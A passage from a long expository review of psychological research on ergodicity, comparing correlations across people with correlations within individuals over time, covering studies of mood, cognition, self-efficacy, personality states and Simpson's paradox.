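In an earlier version of the model, people who had panic attacks always developed persistent worry and avoidance as well. But a large epidemiological survey included people who had occasional attacks and no further symptoms, so the modellers added a belief about whether one can cope with a threat without fleeing, which experience can strengthen or weaken. A comparison of different people thus led them to change a theory of the process within each person, without assuming ergodicity.

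Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that this kind of inference is weaker than direct statistical inference. A survey can count against theories that predict the wrong pattern, but several theories may predict the right one. A prediction may also fail because the assumptions about how people differ are wrong, even if the account of the process is correct. Borsboom and Haslbeck expect time series to narrow the possibilities more than surveys do when a theory concerns change over time.

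Verbal theories are usually too vague to test in this way. "Honesty makes people kinder" could predict almost any correlation in a survey, depending on how quickly the effect builds up, whether it fades, and how much people differed to begin with. Someone would have to specify all of this before the correlation of 0.46 could count for or against the theory.

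## Direct comparisons of group and individual correlations

The mathematics leaves open how far group and individual correlations differ in practice. To find out, a researcher needs many people who each answer the same questions many times, and can then calculate both kinds of correlation from the same answers. Fisher and colleagues did this with six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands:

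- 78 people, 43 with an anxiety disorder or major depression and 35 healthy, who rated their moods and symptoms four times a day for 30 days
- 69 people, most with post-traumatic stress disorder or panic disorder, who had their heart activity recorded in a sleep study
- 83 people with personality disorders who rated their mood once a day for about three months
- 63 people with depression who rated their mood ten times a day for six days, before starting a drug trial
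- 64 people who did the same before starting mindfulness therapy
- 535 members of the Dutch public who rated their mood up to three times a day for 30 days

Each observation in these datasets belongs both to one person's time series and to one cross-section, and Fisher and colleagues used it in both. In the first dataset, they calculated the correlation between, for example, worry and depressed mood within each of 78 people, using an average of 130 observations per person. They then picked 78 occasions at random and calculated the same correlation across the 78 people on each occasion, which gave them 78 correlations of each kind. For the Dutch public, they instead compared 535 individual correlations with 85 group correlations, each calculated across 58 people.

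The table gives the average correlation at each level, with the standard deviation of the correlations in brackets. Positive and negative affect are psychologists' terms for pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

| Dataset | Variables | Across people | Within a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxious, depressed and healthy | Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.23) |
| Same | Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.22) |
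| Same | Fear and avoidance | 0.46 (0.11) | 0.23 (0.23) |
| Sleep study | Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 (0.08) | −0.35 (0.22) |
| Personality disorders | Positive and negative affect | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.23) |
| Drug trial | Positive and negative affect | −0.26 (0.07) | −0.33 (0.28) |
| Mindfulness trial | Positive and negative affect | −0.50 (0.09) | −0.58 (0.21) |
| Dutch public | Same, low-arousal feelings | −0.66 (0.07) | −0.46 (0.21) |
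| Same | Same, high-arousal feelings | −0.43 (0.08) | −0.39 (0.22) |

None of the nine average correlations changes sign between the group and individual levels, though correlations between some other pairs of variables do. In the first dataset, the correlations across people are much higher than those within one person. In the next four rows, the two averages are within 0.08 of each other.

Who was in the samples may explain part of this. The first dataset combined patients with healthy people, and patients tend to score higher on depressed mood, worry and loss of pleasure. That raises the correlations across people without affecting anyone's correlation over time, as in the earlier example of a population whose members averaged either 7 or 3 on both traits. The sleep study also combined patients with healthy people, but those groups did not differ in either heart measure, and the study's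 two averages are nearly equal.

A cross-section also understates the correlation between people's averages when the correlation within people is weaker. If both ICCs in the first dataset were 0.7 and the pooled within-person correlation were 0.47, the formula for cross-sections would give a correlation of 0.87 between people's average depressed mood and their average loss of pleasure.

How closely the two levels match also depends on the questions. Among the Dutch public, the two averages differ by 0.20 for low-arousal feelings but by only 0.04 for high-arousal ones. So the levels may match on one questionnaire and differ on another that measures much the same thing.

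### How much of the spread is sampling error

Fisher and colleagues worried more about the spread of the correlations than about their averages. The standard deviations of the individual correlations were 2.09 to 4 times as large as those of the group correlations. Their abstract calls this a difference in variance, but the ratios are of standard deviations. They wrote that, in the best case, only 68% of individual correlations fell in the range that should contain 99.7% of them according to the group data.

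Hamaker and Ryan objected to this comparison in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences* (2019). When a researcher calculates the same correlation in many cross-sections, the variance of the results is a squared standard error. It measures how precisely a cross-section estimates the group's correlation, and it shrinks as the cross-section includes more people, so it does not predict how much individuals differ.

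The table bears this out. For n independent observations, the standard error of a correlation r is approximately

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

With n = 78, this gives a standard error of 0.05 for a correlation of 0.75, 0.06 for 0.71 and 0.09 for 0.46. The observed standard deviations were 0.07, 0.08 and 0.11, so sampling error accounts for most of the group spread. If the first dataset had contained 7,800 people, the standard error for fear and avoidance would have been about 0.009 instead of 0.09. The individual correlations would then have looked about 26 times as variable as the group ones, even if individuals differed no more than before. The ratios of 2.09 to 4 therefore depend heavily on how many people took part.

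The same problem seems to affect another of their results. They reported that the standard deviations of single variables were 3.79 to 13.20 times as large within individuals as between them. For the people with personality disorders, the ratios were 9.25 for positive affect and 9.14 for negative affect. Both are close to 9.11, the square root of 83, which is the number of people in each cross-section. One would expect a ratio of about that size from comparing the spread of single people's scores with the spread of averages over 83 people.

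*Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, by Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, describes the group spread in its subtitle as "within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". This is reasonable, since every cross-section contained the same people, and some of the excess over the formula may be real change in the group's correlation between occasions. But such instability doesn't measure how individuals differ either.

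Still, the individuals did differ by more than chance. Suppose everybody in the first dataset had the same true correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure, 0.47. With 130 observations each, the formula predicts that their estimated correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.07. The observed figure was 0.23. Since the variances of true differences and sampling error add up, the standard deviation of the true correlations would be

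√(0.23² − 0.07²) ≈ 0.22

Similar calculations give about 0.21 for the other two pairs in that dataset.

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes independent observations, and a person's mood at noon resembles their mood at four o'clock. This autocorrelation makes 130 ratings less informative than 130 independent ones, but it could explain all of the spread only if the 130 ratings were equivalent to between 12 and 18 independent ones. Fisher and colleagues also removed the autocorrelation statistically, by predicting each rating from the previous ones and correlating what was left. The standard deviations in the first dataset hardly changed, falling to between 0.21 and 0.22. The heart data changed much more, with the standard deviation falling from 0.22 to 0.13 and the average correlation weakening from −0.35 to −0.18.

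If the true correlations are roughly normally distributed, about 14% of the people in the first dataset became less avoidant when they were more afraid. Fewer than 2% had a negative relation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure. So a group correlation can have the wrong sign for a sizeable minority of people on one pair of variables and for almost no one on another, even though the individual correlations vary about equally for both pairs.

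*Person, Population, Mechanism* treats fear and avoidance as one of the more striking results, because the two correlated positively in every cross-section but negatively in some individuals. The group correlations average 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so they would almost never be negative, and the negative correlations in individuals are more interesting. Treatments for phobias have people face what they avoid, on the assumption that the fear will fade. Fisher and colleagues suggest testing whether such treatment helps people who show no relation between fear and avoidance. It might, because facing a fear could reduce it over weeks even if fear and avoidance don't move together from hour to hour.

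### Positive and negative feelings

People who often feel good do not necessarily feel bad less often than others. On some questionnaires the two are nearly independent across people, so psychologists have often treated positive and negative affect as separate dimensions. In *Differences in the Between-Person and Within-Person Structures of Affect* (2014), Brose and colleagues tested whether they are also separate within people. They had 101 younger adults rate their mood on a standard list of feelings in 100 daily sessions. They had to leave out five of the negative feelings because these varied so little over time.

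Within individuals, positive and negative affect were not independent. The individual structures differed reliably from the structure across people, some much more than others. Well-being and stress helped predict the size of this difference, so some of the differences between individuals seem to be systematic.

*Are we on the same page?* reaches a similar conclusion from 12 datasets of momentary or daily emotions. To separate the two kinds of variation, it analyzed one pool of data containing all of a person's measurements and another containing occasions from different people. Two dimensions, positive activation and negative activation, best fitted the differences between people, while a single dimension running from unpleasant to pleasant fitted the changes within a person.

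This is hard to reconcile fully with the data of Fisher and colleagues. In their patients with personality disorders, positive and negative affect were almost uncorrelated both between and within people, although the ratings came from the same standard list that Brose and colleagues used. In the two treatment trials, the correlations within people were clearly negative. The trials asked about momentary feelings such as happiness and loneliness, while the patients with personality disorders summarised a whole day and rated more activated feelings such as alertness and hostility. Someone can easily be both alert and hostile during a day, but is less likely to be happy and lonely at the same moment. The number of dimensions within a person may therefore depend partly on the questions and the period they cover.

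### Cognitive performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor called *g*. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) asked whether *g* also describes how one person's performance rises and falls. They used data from the COGITO study, in which 101 participants performed nine cognitive tasks in daily sessions over roughly six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, three episodic memory (for example, recalling lists of words) and three working memory (holding and updating information in mind).

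Schmiedek and colleagues calculated a matrix of the nine tasks' correlations for each person over time and compared it with the corresponding matrix across people from a test before the daily sessions. To express the difference as one number they used the symmetrical Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. For correlation matrices A and B of K variables, it is

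D = tr(AB⁻¹) + tr(BA⁻¹) − 2K

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. D is zero when the matrices are identical. If two tasks correlated at 0.7 across people and 0.1 within a person, it would be about 1.5.

The average divergence between an individual's matrix and the group's was 5.90. If individuals had shared the group's correlations, sampling error would have produced a divergence of about 0.85, and no individual's confidence interval included a value that low. For comparison, Schmiedek and colleagues calculated that the group's matrix diverged by 0.80 from a hypothetical matrix in which the three abilities were unrelated and by 11.36 from one in which they were perfectly correlated.

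Practice might explain why the individuals' correlations differed from the group's. People improve on many tasks at once over 100 sessions, and this shared trend raises the correlations within a person, as with the pupils who practised two unrelated skills. Schmiedek and colleagues therefore subtracted a smoothed trend from each person's scores. The average divergence between individuals fell by more than half, from 6.84 to 3.01, but their average divergence from the group fell only from 5.90 to 5.67. So practice explains little of the divergence from the group, though it helps to explain why the individuals differed from one another.

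The general factor was much weaker within individuals. One measure, with a maximum of 3, shows how evenly all nine tasks contribute to the strongest factor. The group scored 2.93, while individuals averaged 2.08 before trends were removed and 1.06 afterwards. The factor may be weaker within individuals because genes and schooling, which affect many abilities, differ between people but hardly change for an adult over six months. The general factor that Helzer and colleagues found in moral traits could likewise reflect lasting influences such as upbringing.

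Schmiedek and colleagues also tested how useful the correlations were for prediction. In about 90,000 predictions, they estimated a person's score on one task on a given day from the same person's scores on the other eight. Predictions were best with weights from that person's own correlations, worse with the average of everyone's within-person correlations, and worst with the correlations across people. A person's own weights should have some advantage, because they came from the same person's record. But with trends removed, the across-people weights were no better for almost all tasks than predicting the person's usual score. The across-people weights did better than the other two sets at predicting differences between people.

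These results and three others in this debate come from the same sample, so they are not independent. The 101 adults also provided the mood ratings analysed by Brose and colleagues and the attentiveness ratings analysed by Voelkle and colleagues, and *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* applies its method to their scores on the same nine tasks. They were mostly unmarried young Germans, two-thirds of them university students, who were willing to come to a laboratory a hundred times.

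### Symptoms and hormones

Researchers have made similar comparisons for borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. When 252 people, 74 of them with the disorder, reported their symptoms five times a day, the structure of the symptoms differed considerably from person to person and from the structure across people, by more than chance would produce. An individual's symptoms also tended to form more factors that explained less of the variance, so they were less closely related over time than across people. This resembles the weaker general factor in cognitive performance, but it is a more independent result because it comes from different people, 165 of whom completed a second round of reports 18 months later.

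People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* cites a study of 30 individuals in which the relation between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. This comparison is looser than the others because the first result is about who has a disorder and the second is about passing changes in mood. The two results could differ even if cortisol worked the same way in everyone.

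### An index of lost information

A matrix for every person is hard to summarise, and researchers may want a single test of whether one structure fits everyone. *Toward a Psychology of Individuals* (Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen, 2025) proposes an ergodicity information index for this purpose. The index estimates how much information is lost when a single between-person structure represents all individuals.

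The index uses networks in which points represent variables and links join variables that go together. A researcher estimates one network for each person and one for the population, then combines the individual networks into one using prime numbers. Suppose three people have the numbers 2, 3 and 5. A link between honesty and kindness that appears only in the first and third person's networks gets the value 2 × 5 = 10, and a link that appears in all three gets 30. Each whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the combined network shows exactly which people have each link.

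According to the documentation of EGAnet's *ergoInfo*, the function that computes the index, the next step is to calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of the combined network and of the population network. This is the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce each one. No method can calculate it exactly in general, so researchers approximate it. If everybody has the same links, every link in the combined network has the same value, and a short program can reproduce it. The more people's networks differ, the longer the program has to be.

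In simulations, the index distinguished ergodic systems from non-ergodic ones. Golino and colleagues then applied it to a real personality dataset and a real neuroscience dataset, and a statistical test classified both as non-ergodic. They also grouped the people in each dataset by how similar their networks were, and found that within some groups, a single structure could represent everyone without significant loss of information. In the neuroscience data, two of the groups corresponded to younger and older adults.

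This result is more hopeful for generalising, because a finding that fails for a whole population may still hold for a recognisable part of it. But an algorithm that groups similar people will tend to produce groups whose members look alike, so checking whether the groups reappear in new data would be a stronger test. The groups are also "ergodic" only in a loose sense, because a network contains the links between variables but not their averages. Two people in the same group could differ greatly in how kind they usually are.

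Hamaker and Schuurman conclude from the studies by Fisher and colleagues and by Golino and colleagues that some people may be similar some of the time, but that individuals generally differ at least somewhat. Because ergodicity is a strict condition, this would be true even if the differences were small. The comparisons of mood, cognition and symptoms are more informative because they also show roughly how large the differences are, and these are often large enough to matter for predictions about individuals.

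### How often researchers assume ergodicity

Most psychologists do not make such comparisons before they write about individuals. Speelman, Parker and colleagues, in *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, examined a year of articles in three highly cited journals, one each in clinical, educational and cognitive psychology. They looked for the ergodic fallacy, their term for assuming ergodicity without checking. They found it in the vast majority of articles, and most often in cognitive psychology. They had predicted this difference between fields because cognitive psychologists typically make claims about mechanisms that everyone is supposed to share, while clinical and educational psychologists are more concerned with whether an intervention works.

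The count is good evidence that researchers rarely check, but it doesn't measure the proportion of articles with false conclusions, since a single finding can hold for most individuals without ergodicity. Loose wording may also account for some of the cases. A psychologist who writes that a lack of sleep impairs memory may mean only that it does so on average, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the psychologist confused the two levels or left out a qualification.

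## Associations that reverse between the two levels

Some associations are positive across people and negative within each person, or the other way round. Kurz (2019) quotes Hamaker's standard example, typing, at length in *Individuals are not small groups, II*. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, because experience improves both speed and accuracy. But any typist who tries to go faster than usual will make more errors. An employer who told staff to type faster because fast typists are accurate would therefore get more errors.

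Hamaker's typing example is an illustration based on common experience, not measurements. To show what such data would look like, Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. Average speed and average errors had a correlation of −0.8 across typists, while speed and errors had a correlation of 0.3 in each typist's fluctuations around their own averages. On a single occasion, the correlation across typists was −0.70. The positive correlation within typists hardly affected it because Kurz made the averages vary 16 times as much as the fluctuations.

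### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Simpson's paradox occurs when an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Kurz's companion post, *Individuals are not small groups, I* (2019), gives the figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants. In five of the six, men and women had similar chances of admission. The other department admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men. Women had applied disproportionately to departments that rejected most applicants.

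The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a result about groups must also hold for the individuals in them. The sociologist William Robinson made the problem well known in 1950, and psychologists now also use the term for inferring what happens within a person from differences between people. Kurz calls the fallacy "something of a special case" of Simpson's paradox, with each person as a subgroup. It seems clearer to keep the two apart, because a researcher can commit the fallacy when no association reverses, and even when the conclusion happens to be true.

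### Speed and accuracy

The trade-off between speed and accuracy is a well-established empirical example of this reversal, according to Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*. Faster people are generally more accurate, but each person becomes less accurate when they hurry. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains this by a limited resource that both speed and accuracy require. People with more of it do better at both, but anyone who uses more of it for speed has less left for accuracy.

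A small model shows when this produces a reversal. Let R be the amount of the resource, and let u be how far someone favours speed over accuracy:

speed = R/2 + u

accuracy = R/2 − u

If R and u are independent, the correlation between speed and accuracy is

r = (Var(R)/4 − Var(u)) / (Var(R)/4 + Var(u))

So r is positive when the resource varies a lot and negative when priorities vary a lot. The formula applies both between people, using the variances of their averages, and within one person, using the variances of that person's fluctuations. The figures in this table are invented.

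| Level | Var(R) | Var(u) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across people | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Within a person | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Within a person who also gets tired | 20 | 3 | 0.25 |

*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* assumes the first two correlations in a worked example about typing. With these variances, half of the variance in each measure lies between people, so a survey on one day would give a correlation of exactly 0.

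In the last row the reversal disappears, because tiredness reduces the resource and so makes typing both slower and less accurate. Something similar seems to happen in offices. In *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*, the workers whose typing slowed most during an afternoon also tended to increase their use of the backspace key the most (r = 0.62). There was no such relation in the morning. These correlations compare changes across people, so they don't directly measure the correlation within one typist, but they suggest that tiredness affects speed and accuracy together.

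The trade-off may also not appear when nobody is in a hurry. *Writing with the Eyes*, a study of typing by eye movement, found that the fastest participants had the lowest error rates, as in Hamaker's example. But their best performances showed no trade-off, probably because the experimenters did not rush them.

### Brain activity and self-control

The largest recent study of reversals concerns cognitive control, the ability to hold back an action that no longer fits the situation. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* analyzed data from over 4,000 children who lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed. On 60 of the 360 trials, they received a signal to stop. Nobody can directly observe how long it takes to cancel a movement, so the researchers estimated this time for each trial with a computational model.

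Children who stopped faster had more activity in most of 14 brain networks when they stopped successfully. Within a child, several networks were more active on trials when stopping was slower. In five networks, both associations were statistically significant and had opposite signs. In five others, only the association across children was significant.

Compensation is a plausible explanation. Children who are good at stopping may respond strongly to the signal, while any child may have to make an extra effort when their attention is poor. The correlations don't establish this, though, and the two analyses measured brain activity slightly differently. The analysis across children used the average difference between successful stopping and ordinary responses, while the one within children used fluctuations from trial to trial.

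The direction of the within-child association also differed between children. As a run of ordinary trials got longer, 1,936 of the children increasingly expected a stop signal, which is the sensible strategy, while 2,487 expected one less and less. In half of the networks, stopping time was associated with activity in opposite directions in these two subgroups.

### Confidence and performance

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a particular task. Confident people tend to perform better, and Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the concept, argued that the confidence itself helps. In *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001) suspected that the correlation mostly reflects past performance, since people who are good at a task do well at it, which makes them confident.

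In one study, 56 undergraduates repeatedly played Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on their guesses. After a player became more confident, the next game tended to go worse. Players do well by thinking carefully about the feedback, and they may think less carefully when they feel confident. Yet across players in the Mastermind studies, average confidence and average performance correlated at 0.54, according to Vancouver's *Response to Bandura*. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) studied the game further and, in one study, counted logical errors.

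Students preparing for exams showed a similar pattern. Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, asked 63 undergraduates before each of five exams what grade they thought they would get if they took it immediately. When students were more confident than usual, they planned to study less and did worse on the exam.

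Bandura and Edwin Locke argued in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that nine meta-analyses contradict the Mastermind results. But the typical study of self-efficacy compares different people, so it doesn't test what happens within one person. Bandura also objected that Mastermind is a guessing game. Vancouver answered that some people were consistently better at it than others, which could not happen in a game of pure chance. That is a good answer, but the results might still not generalise to tasks that people learn gradually.

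*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* tested two such tasks, one in a classroom and one on a computer. People became more confident after doing well, but greater confidence did not predict better performance the next time. This result is weaker than a reversal, and it fits Vancouver and Gullekson's summary that the effect within people is usually null or weakly negative.

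Vancouver and Gullekson also found a negative effect across people in an experiment. Raising self-efficacy reduced motivation and the quality of performance, although participants took on more tasks. Random assignment removed differences in skill, which are the main reason confident people usually do better. So the association between people can also be negative, depending on what varies in the comparison.

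The sign of an association can also differ between two decisions by the same person. In *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2015), participants had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could. Before each square appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, up to ten seconds. They were more likely to skip small squares, which they had little confidence of hitting, but when they attempted one, they gave it more time than a large square.

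Beck and Schmidt predicted that confident people would save effort mainly when time was short, and in their study of a mathematics test, this tendency was clearest under that condition. Spending less time on one problem can improve the total score if it leaves more time for the others, so a negative relation on a single task need not mean that confidence does harm overall.

### Neuroticism and conscientiousness

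The reversal most relevant to the structure of personality involves neuroticism and conscientiousness, two of the Big Five. Neurotic people tend to be less conscientious than others, with a correlation of −0.52 in a meta-analysis that corrected for measurement error. Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian (2010), in *It depends how you look at it*, examined whether people also become less conscientious when they feel more neurotic.

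The researchers gave handheld computers to 115 managers at three large Australian companies. The computers beeped five times each working day for three weeks. Each beep prompted the managers to rate feelings such as tension, frustration, sadness and stress, and how hard, efficiently, systematically and attentively they were working. They answered about half of the beeps, which produced 4,378 reports.

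On an ordinary personality questionnaire, neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated at −0.45 across the managers. The managers' averages over the three weeks correlated at −0.26. Within individual managers, the correlation averaged +0.11. It was zero or positive for 72% of them and negative, as in the group, for the other 28%. The reversal is real but small, and it does not show that stress makes managers in general work much harder.

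About 50% of the variance in neuroticism and 25% of the variance in conscientiousness lay between managers. Putting these shares into the formula for a cross-section gives

r_cross ≈ −0.26 × 0.35 + 0.11 × 0.61 ≈ −0.02

A researcher who surveyed these managers at a single beep would probably have found no relation. The questionnaire shows a clear negative correlation because people describe on it what they are usually like.

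Beckmann and colleagues suggest two explanations for the positive relation within managers. Demands such as deadlines may make people both tense and hard-working, because they compensate for a difficult moment by trying harder. Alternatively, hard work may itself be unpleasant. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, although the result did not change when the researchers controlled for time of day.

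The negative correlation across people may instead come from how they present themselves. Calmness and conscientiousness are both flattering, so people who like to present themselves well will claim both. Beckmann and colleagues cite evidence that the Big Five are more independent of one another when researchers combine self-ratings with ratings by peers and parents. If self-presentation accounts for part of the −0.45, we can learn little from that part about how neuroticism and conscientiousness work in anyone.

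The setting probably matters too. The managers were at work, where employers reward effort and a tense person has reason to keep going. The same tension on a free afternoon might lead them to put things off. The four questions about work also covered only part of conscientiousness, and managers' average answers to them correlated at 0.24 with their questionnaire scores.

### When to expect a reversal

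A stable third variable, such as skill, can produce an association between people, but a reversal also needs something that produces the opposite association within each person. If skill were the only reason that fast typists are accurate, speed and accuracy would be unrelated within a typist, whose skill hardly changes from one hour to the next. In typing, the opposite association comes from the division of attention, and among the managers it may come from the extra effort that people make under pressure.

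We should therefore expect a reversal when people differ widely in something that helps with both measures, but each person has to give up some of one to get more of the other. We should also expect one when people who do well on one measure tend to do well on the other, but each person works harder at the second whenever the first gets worse. A reversal is unlikely when the same cause acts in the same direction at both levels. Height and weight are an obvious example. Beckmann and colleagues cite a less obvious one, extraversion and positive feelings, which are positively correlated both across people and within each person.

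By this reasoning, how a person's honesty and kindness correlate over time should depend on the situations they face. Someone commenting on a friend's bad novel may have to trade honesty against kindness, while someone returning a lost wallet does not. The two traits could therefore correlate negatively across a week of awkward conversations and positively across a week of ordinary favours. A change of mood might also raise or lower both. The cases above don't show which of these patterns is more common.

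### How common reversals are

Kievit and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox is more common than researchers think. They cite a simulation in which Pavlides and Perlman generated random tables with two subgroups and two yes-or-no variables. In 1.67% of the tables, both subgroups showed an association opposite to that of the whole. This figure doesn't estimate how often correlations across people and within people have opposite signs, because real data are not random tables. Also, a study that follows a hundred people has a hundred subgroups, which need not all show the same association.

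The published cases are also a poor guide to how often reversals occur. Kievit and colleagues point out that researchers may be keen to publish a reversal because it is surprising, or may put it aside because the results look contradictory. Many reversals must also go unnoticed, because people often miss them even when they have all the figures. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, participants correctly noted that women applied more often to the graduate school that was harder to get into, and they knew how often each school accepted men and women. They still concluded from the overall figures that the university discriminated against women.

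The average association probably differs in strength between the levels much more often than it reverses. None of the nine average correlations from Fisher and colleagues changed sign, though several differed considerably in size. In the study of children's brains, an association vanished within children in as many networks as it reversed. But Beckmann and colleagues chose their pair of traits partly because they expected a reversal, and Vancouver and colleagues chose self-efficacy partly for the same reason. Nobody seems to have drawn a representative sample of psychological associations and counted how many reverse.

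Even a small reversal can matter. Kievit and colleagues note that if an effect changes from strongly to moderately positive, an intervention may only become less worthwhile, but if the effect changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the intervention becomes harmful.

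## The factor structure of daily personality states

Most of the comparisons so far involve two variables at a time. The Big Five is a claim about how dozens of descriptions, such as *helpful*, *shy* and *hard-working*, group together across people. The same descriptions might group differently across one person's days. In a 2017 talk, Hamaker traced this question to Cattell, who asked how the factors found across people (R-technique) relate to those found in one person over time (P-technique). Psychologists have tried to answer it for the Big Five by having people keep diaries of their personality states.

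### Factoring one person's diary

Suppose a student rates herself on 30 adjectives every evening for 90 days. A researcher correlates each adjective with every other across the days, which gives 435 correlations, all of them about this one student. P-technique explains them by writing her answers on day t as

y(t) = τ + Λη(t) + ε(t)

Here τ contains her usual answers, η(t) her levels on a few factors that day, Λ the loadings, and ε(t) whatever is specific to each adjective, including error. The covariances among the adjectives are then

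Σ = ΛΨΛ′ + Θ

where Ψ contains the variances and covariances of the factors, and Θ the error variances. The researcher looks for a small number of factors that reproduces the correlations well, and interprets each factor by the adjectives that load on it. If the student is more helpful, more considerate and less selfish on the same days, the factor looks like agreeableness.

Basic P-technique ignores the order of the days, so shuffling the diary entries would not change the result. In *Statistical modeling of the individual*, Hamaker, Dolan and Molenaar (2005) instead used time series models, which can include the influence of one day on the next. They used measurements of Big Five states to show how to test whether individuals share a structure and whether that structure matches the one across people.

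Different sets of loadings can reproduce the same correlations. Suppose the adjectives for kindness load 0.7 on one factor and 0 on a second, while those for diligence load 0 and 0.7. Loadings of 0.5 and 0.5 for kindness, and 0.5 and −0.5 for diligence, reproduce practically the same correlations. The first version has a kindness factor and a diligence factor, while the second has a factor for good days in general and another that contrasts kindness with diligence. One version is a rotation of the other, so two researchers could report different factors from the same diary. To compare diaries fairly, a researcher can rotate each person's loadings as close as possible to a chosen target, a method called Procrustes rotation. Molenaar considers two factor models equivalent if such a rotation turns the loadings of one into those of the other.

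### Separating the two levels in many diaries

P-technique needs a long record of each person. Multilevel factor analysis manages with shorter ones by combining everybody's. It fits one factor model to the lasting differences between people's averages (B, for between) and another to the daily deviations from those averages (W, for within):

Σ_B = Λ_BΨ_BΛ_B′ + Θ_B

Σ_W = Λ_WΨ_WΛ_W′ + Θ_W

The between-person and within-person models may have different loadings and even different numbers of factors. *Using a few snapshots to distinguish mountains from waves* (Hamaker, Schuurman and Zijlmans, 2017) shows that the factors in cross-sectional data are a mix of between-person and within-person factors. The paper answers Cattell's question by testing whether Λ_B = Λ_W, which would mean that people fluctuate along the same dimensions on which they differ from one another. *Can the Big Five Explain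 Both Interindividual Differences and Intraindividual Changes* applies the same model to yearly ratings.

Even with equal loadings, Ψ_B and Ψ_W can differ, so kindness and diligence could correlate positively across people and negatively across days. The standard model also pools everyone's fluctuations into a single Σ_W, which describes an average within-person structure that may not match any particular person's.

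### What the diaries show

The best-known P-technique study of the Big Five is *The Big-5 as States* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1998). In it, 22 students rated themselves on 30 items chosen as Big Five markers, on 90 consecutive days. Most students distinguished well between days in their ratings, so there was real variation to analyse. Borkenau and Ostendorf calculated the correlations between items across days for each student, factored them, and rotated the results towards a reference structure from studies of differences between people. The structure they got by averaging the correlations over all the students matched the reference substantially, but individual students' structures matched it less well.

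Borkenau and Ostendorf concluded that the Big Five are useful for describing how states vary over time. They also recommended distinguishing sharply between the five-factor model and the trait approach. That seems right, since dimensions can be convenient for describing how a person varies from day to day without being lasting traits.

Later reanalyses put more weight on the individual diaries. In *The integrated trait-state model*, Hamaker, Nesselroade and Molenaar (2007) argued that existing models for separating traits from states made assumptions the evidence did not support, and proposed a model that lets researchers test those assumptions. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism*, Molenaar and Campbell factor-analysed each person's data separately and found two, three or four factors, depending on the person. The pattern of loadings also differed between people. Molenaar and Campbell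 concluded that the Big Five structure "cannot be generalized to the level of variation within each subject".

Larger studies with multilevel models seem at first to contradict this. In *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale*, Ringwald and colleagues (2022) tested 20-item and 10-item scales in three samples totaling 1,041 people. Five factors fitted the data well both between and within people, though the scales had limitations, including low reliability. *Assessing Personality States* introduces a German inventory of Big Five states and also reports evidence that the inventory's items have the intended structure. In the larger of its two studies, 1,725 people completed 18,905 assessments over three days.

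That is about 11 assessments per person, which is plenty to estimate an average structure but far too few to factor-analyze each person's data separately. With 11 independent observations, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.32.

Schock, Hausinger and Pletzer (2024), in *Downscaling with benefits*, collected 4,976 daily diaries from 73 people, about 68 each, and searched them for sets of items whose loadings were consistent within and between people. They then tested the resulting scales on 5,123 diaries from another 71 people. Within-person structures differed among individuals, but some facets, which are narrower components of the broad traits, had comparable structures within and between people.

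It makes sense that narrow facets would generalise better than broad factors. *Talkative* and *quiet* are nearly opposite answers to the same question, so they should move in opposite directions in almost anyone. Whether *talkative* also goes with *energetic* depends more on how a person lives. But Schock and colleagues were looking for facets that people share, so finding some doesn't mean that people would also share most of the Big Five.

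For daily symptoms and problem behaviour, even the average structure within people can differ from the structure between people. *Examining the Dynamic Structure of Daily Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* analysed 9,041 reports from 101 people about inward distress, such as anxiety, and outward problems, such as aggression. It retained two factors between people and four within them. Statistical power may explain part of this difference. With only 101 people, the test was unlikely to detect a third or fourth factor between them, while with 9,041 reports it could detect even small departures from a simpler model within them. But the other measures of fit within people also improved appreciably with more factors, so the extra factors are probably not just a product of the large sample. Gilbert's *The Convergence Problem* describes a 2025 analysis by Wright, Ringwald and Zimmermann of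 27 daily facets of psychopathology, which also found systematic differences between the two levels.

### How an average can look like the Big Five when few people do

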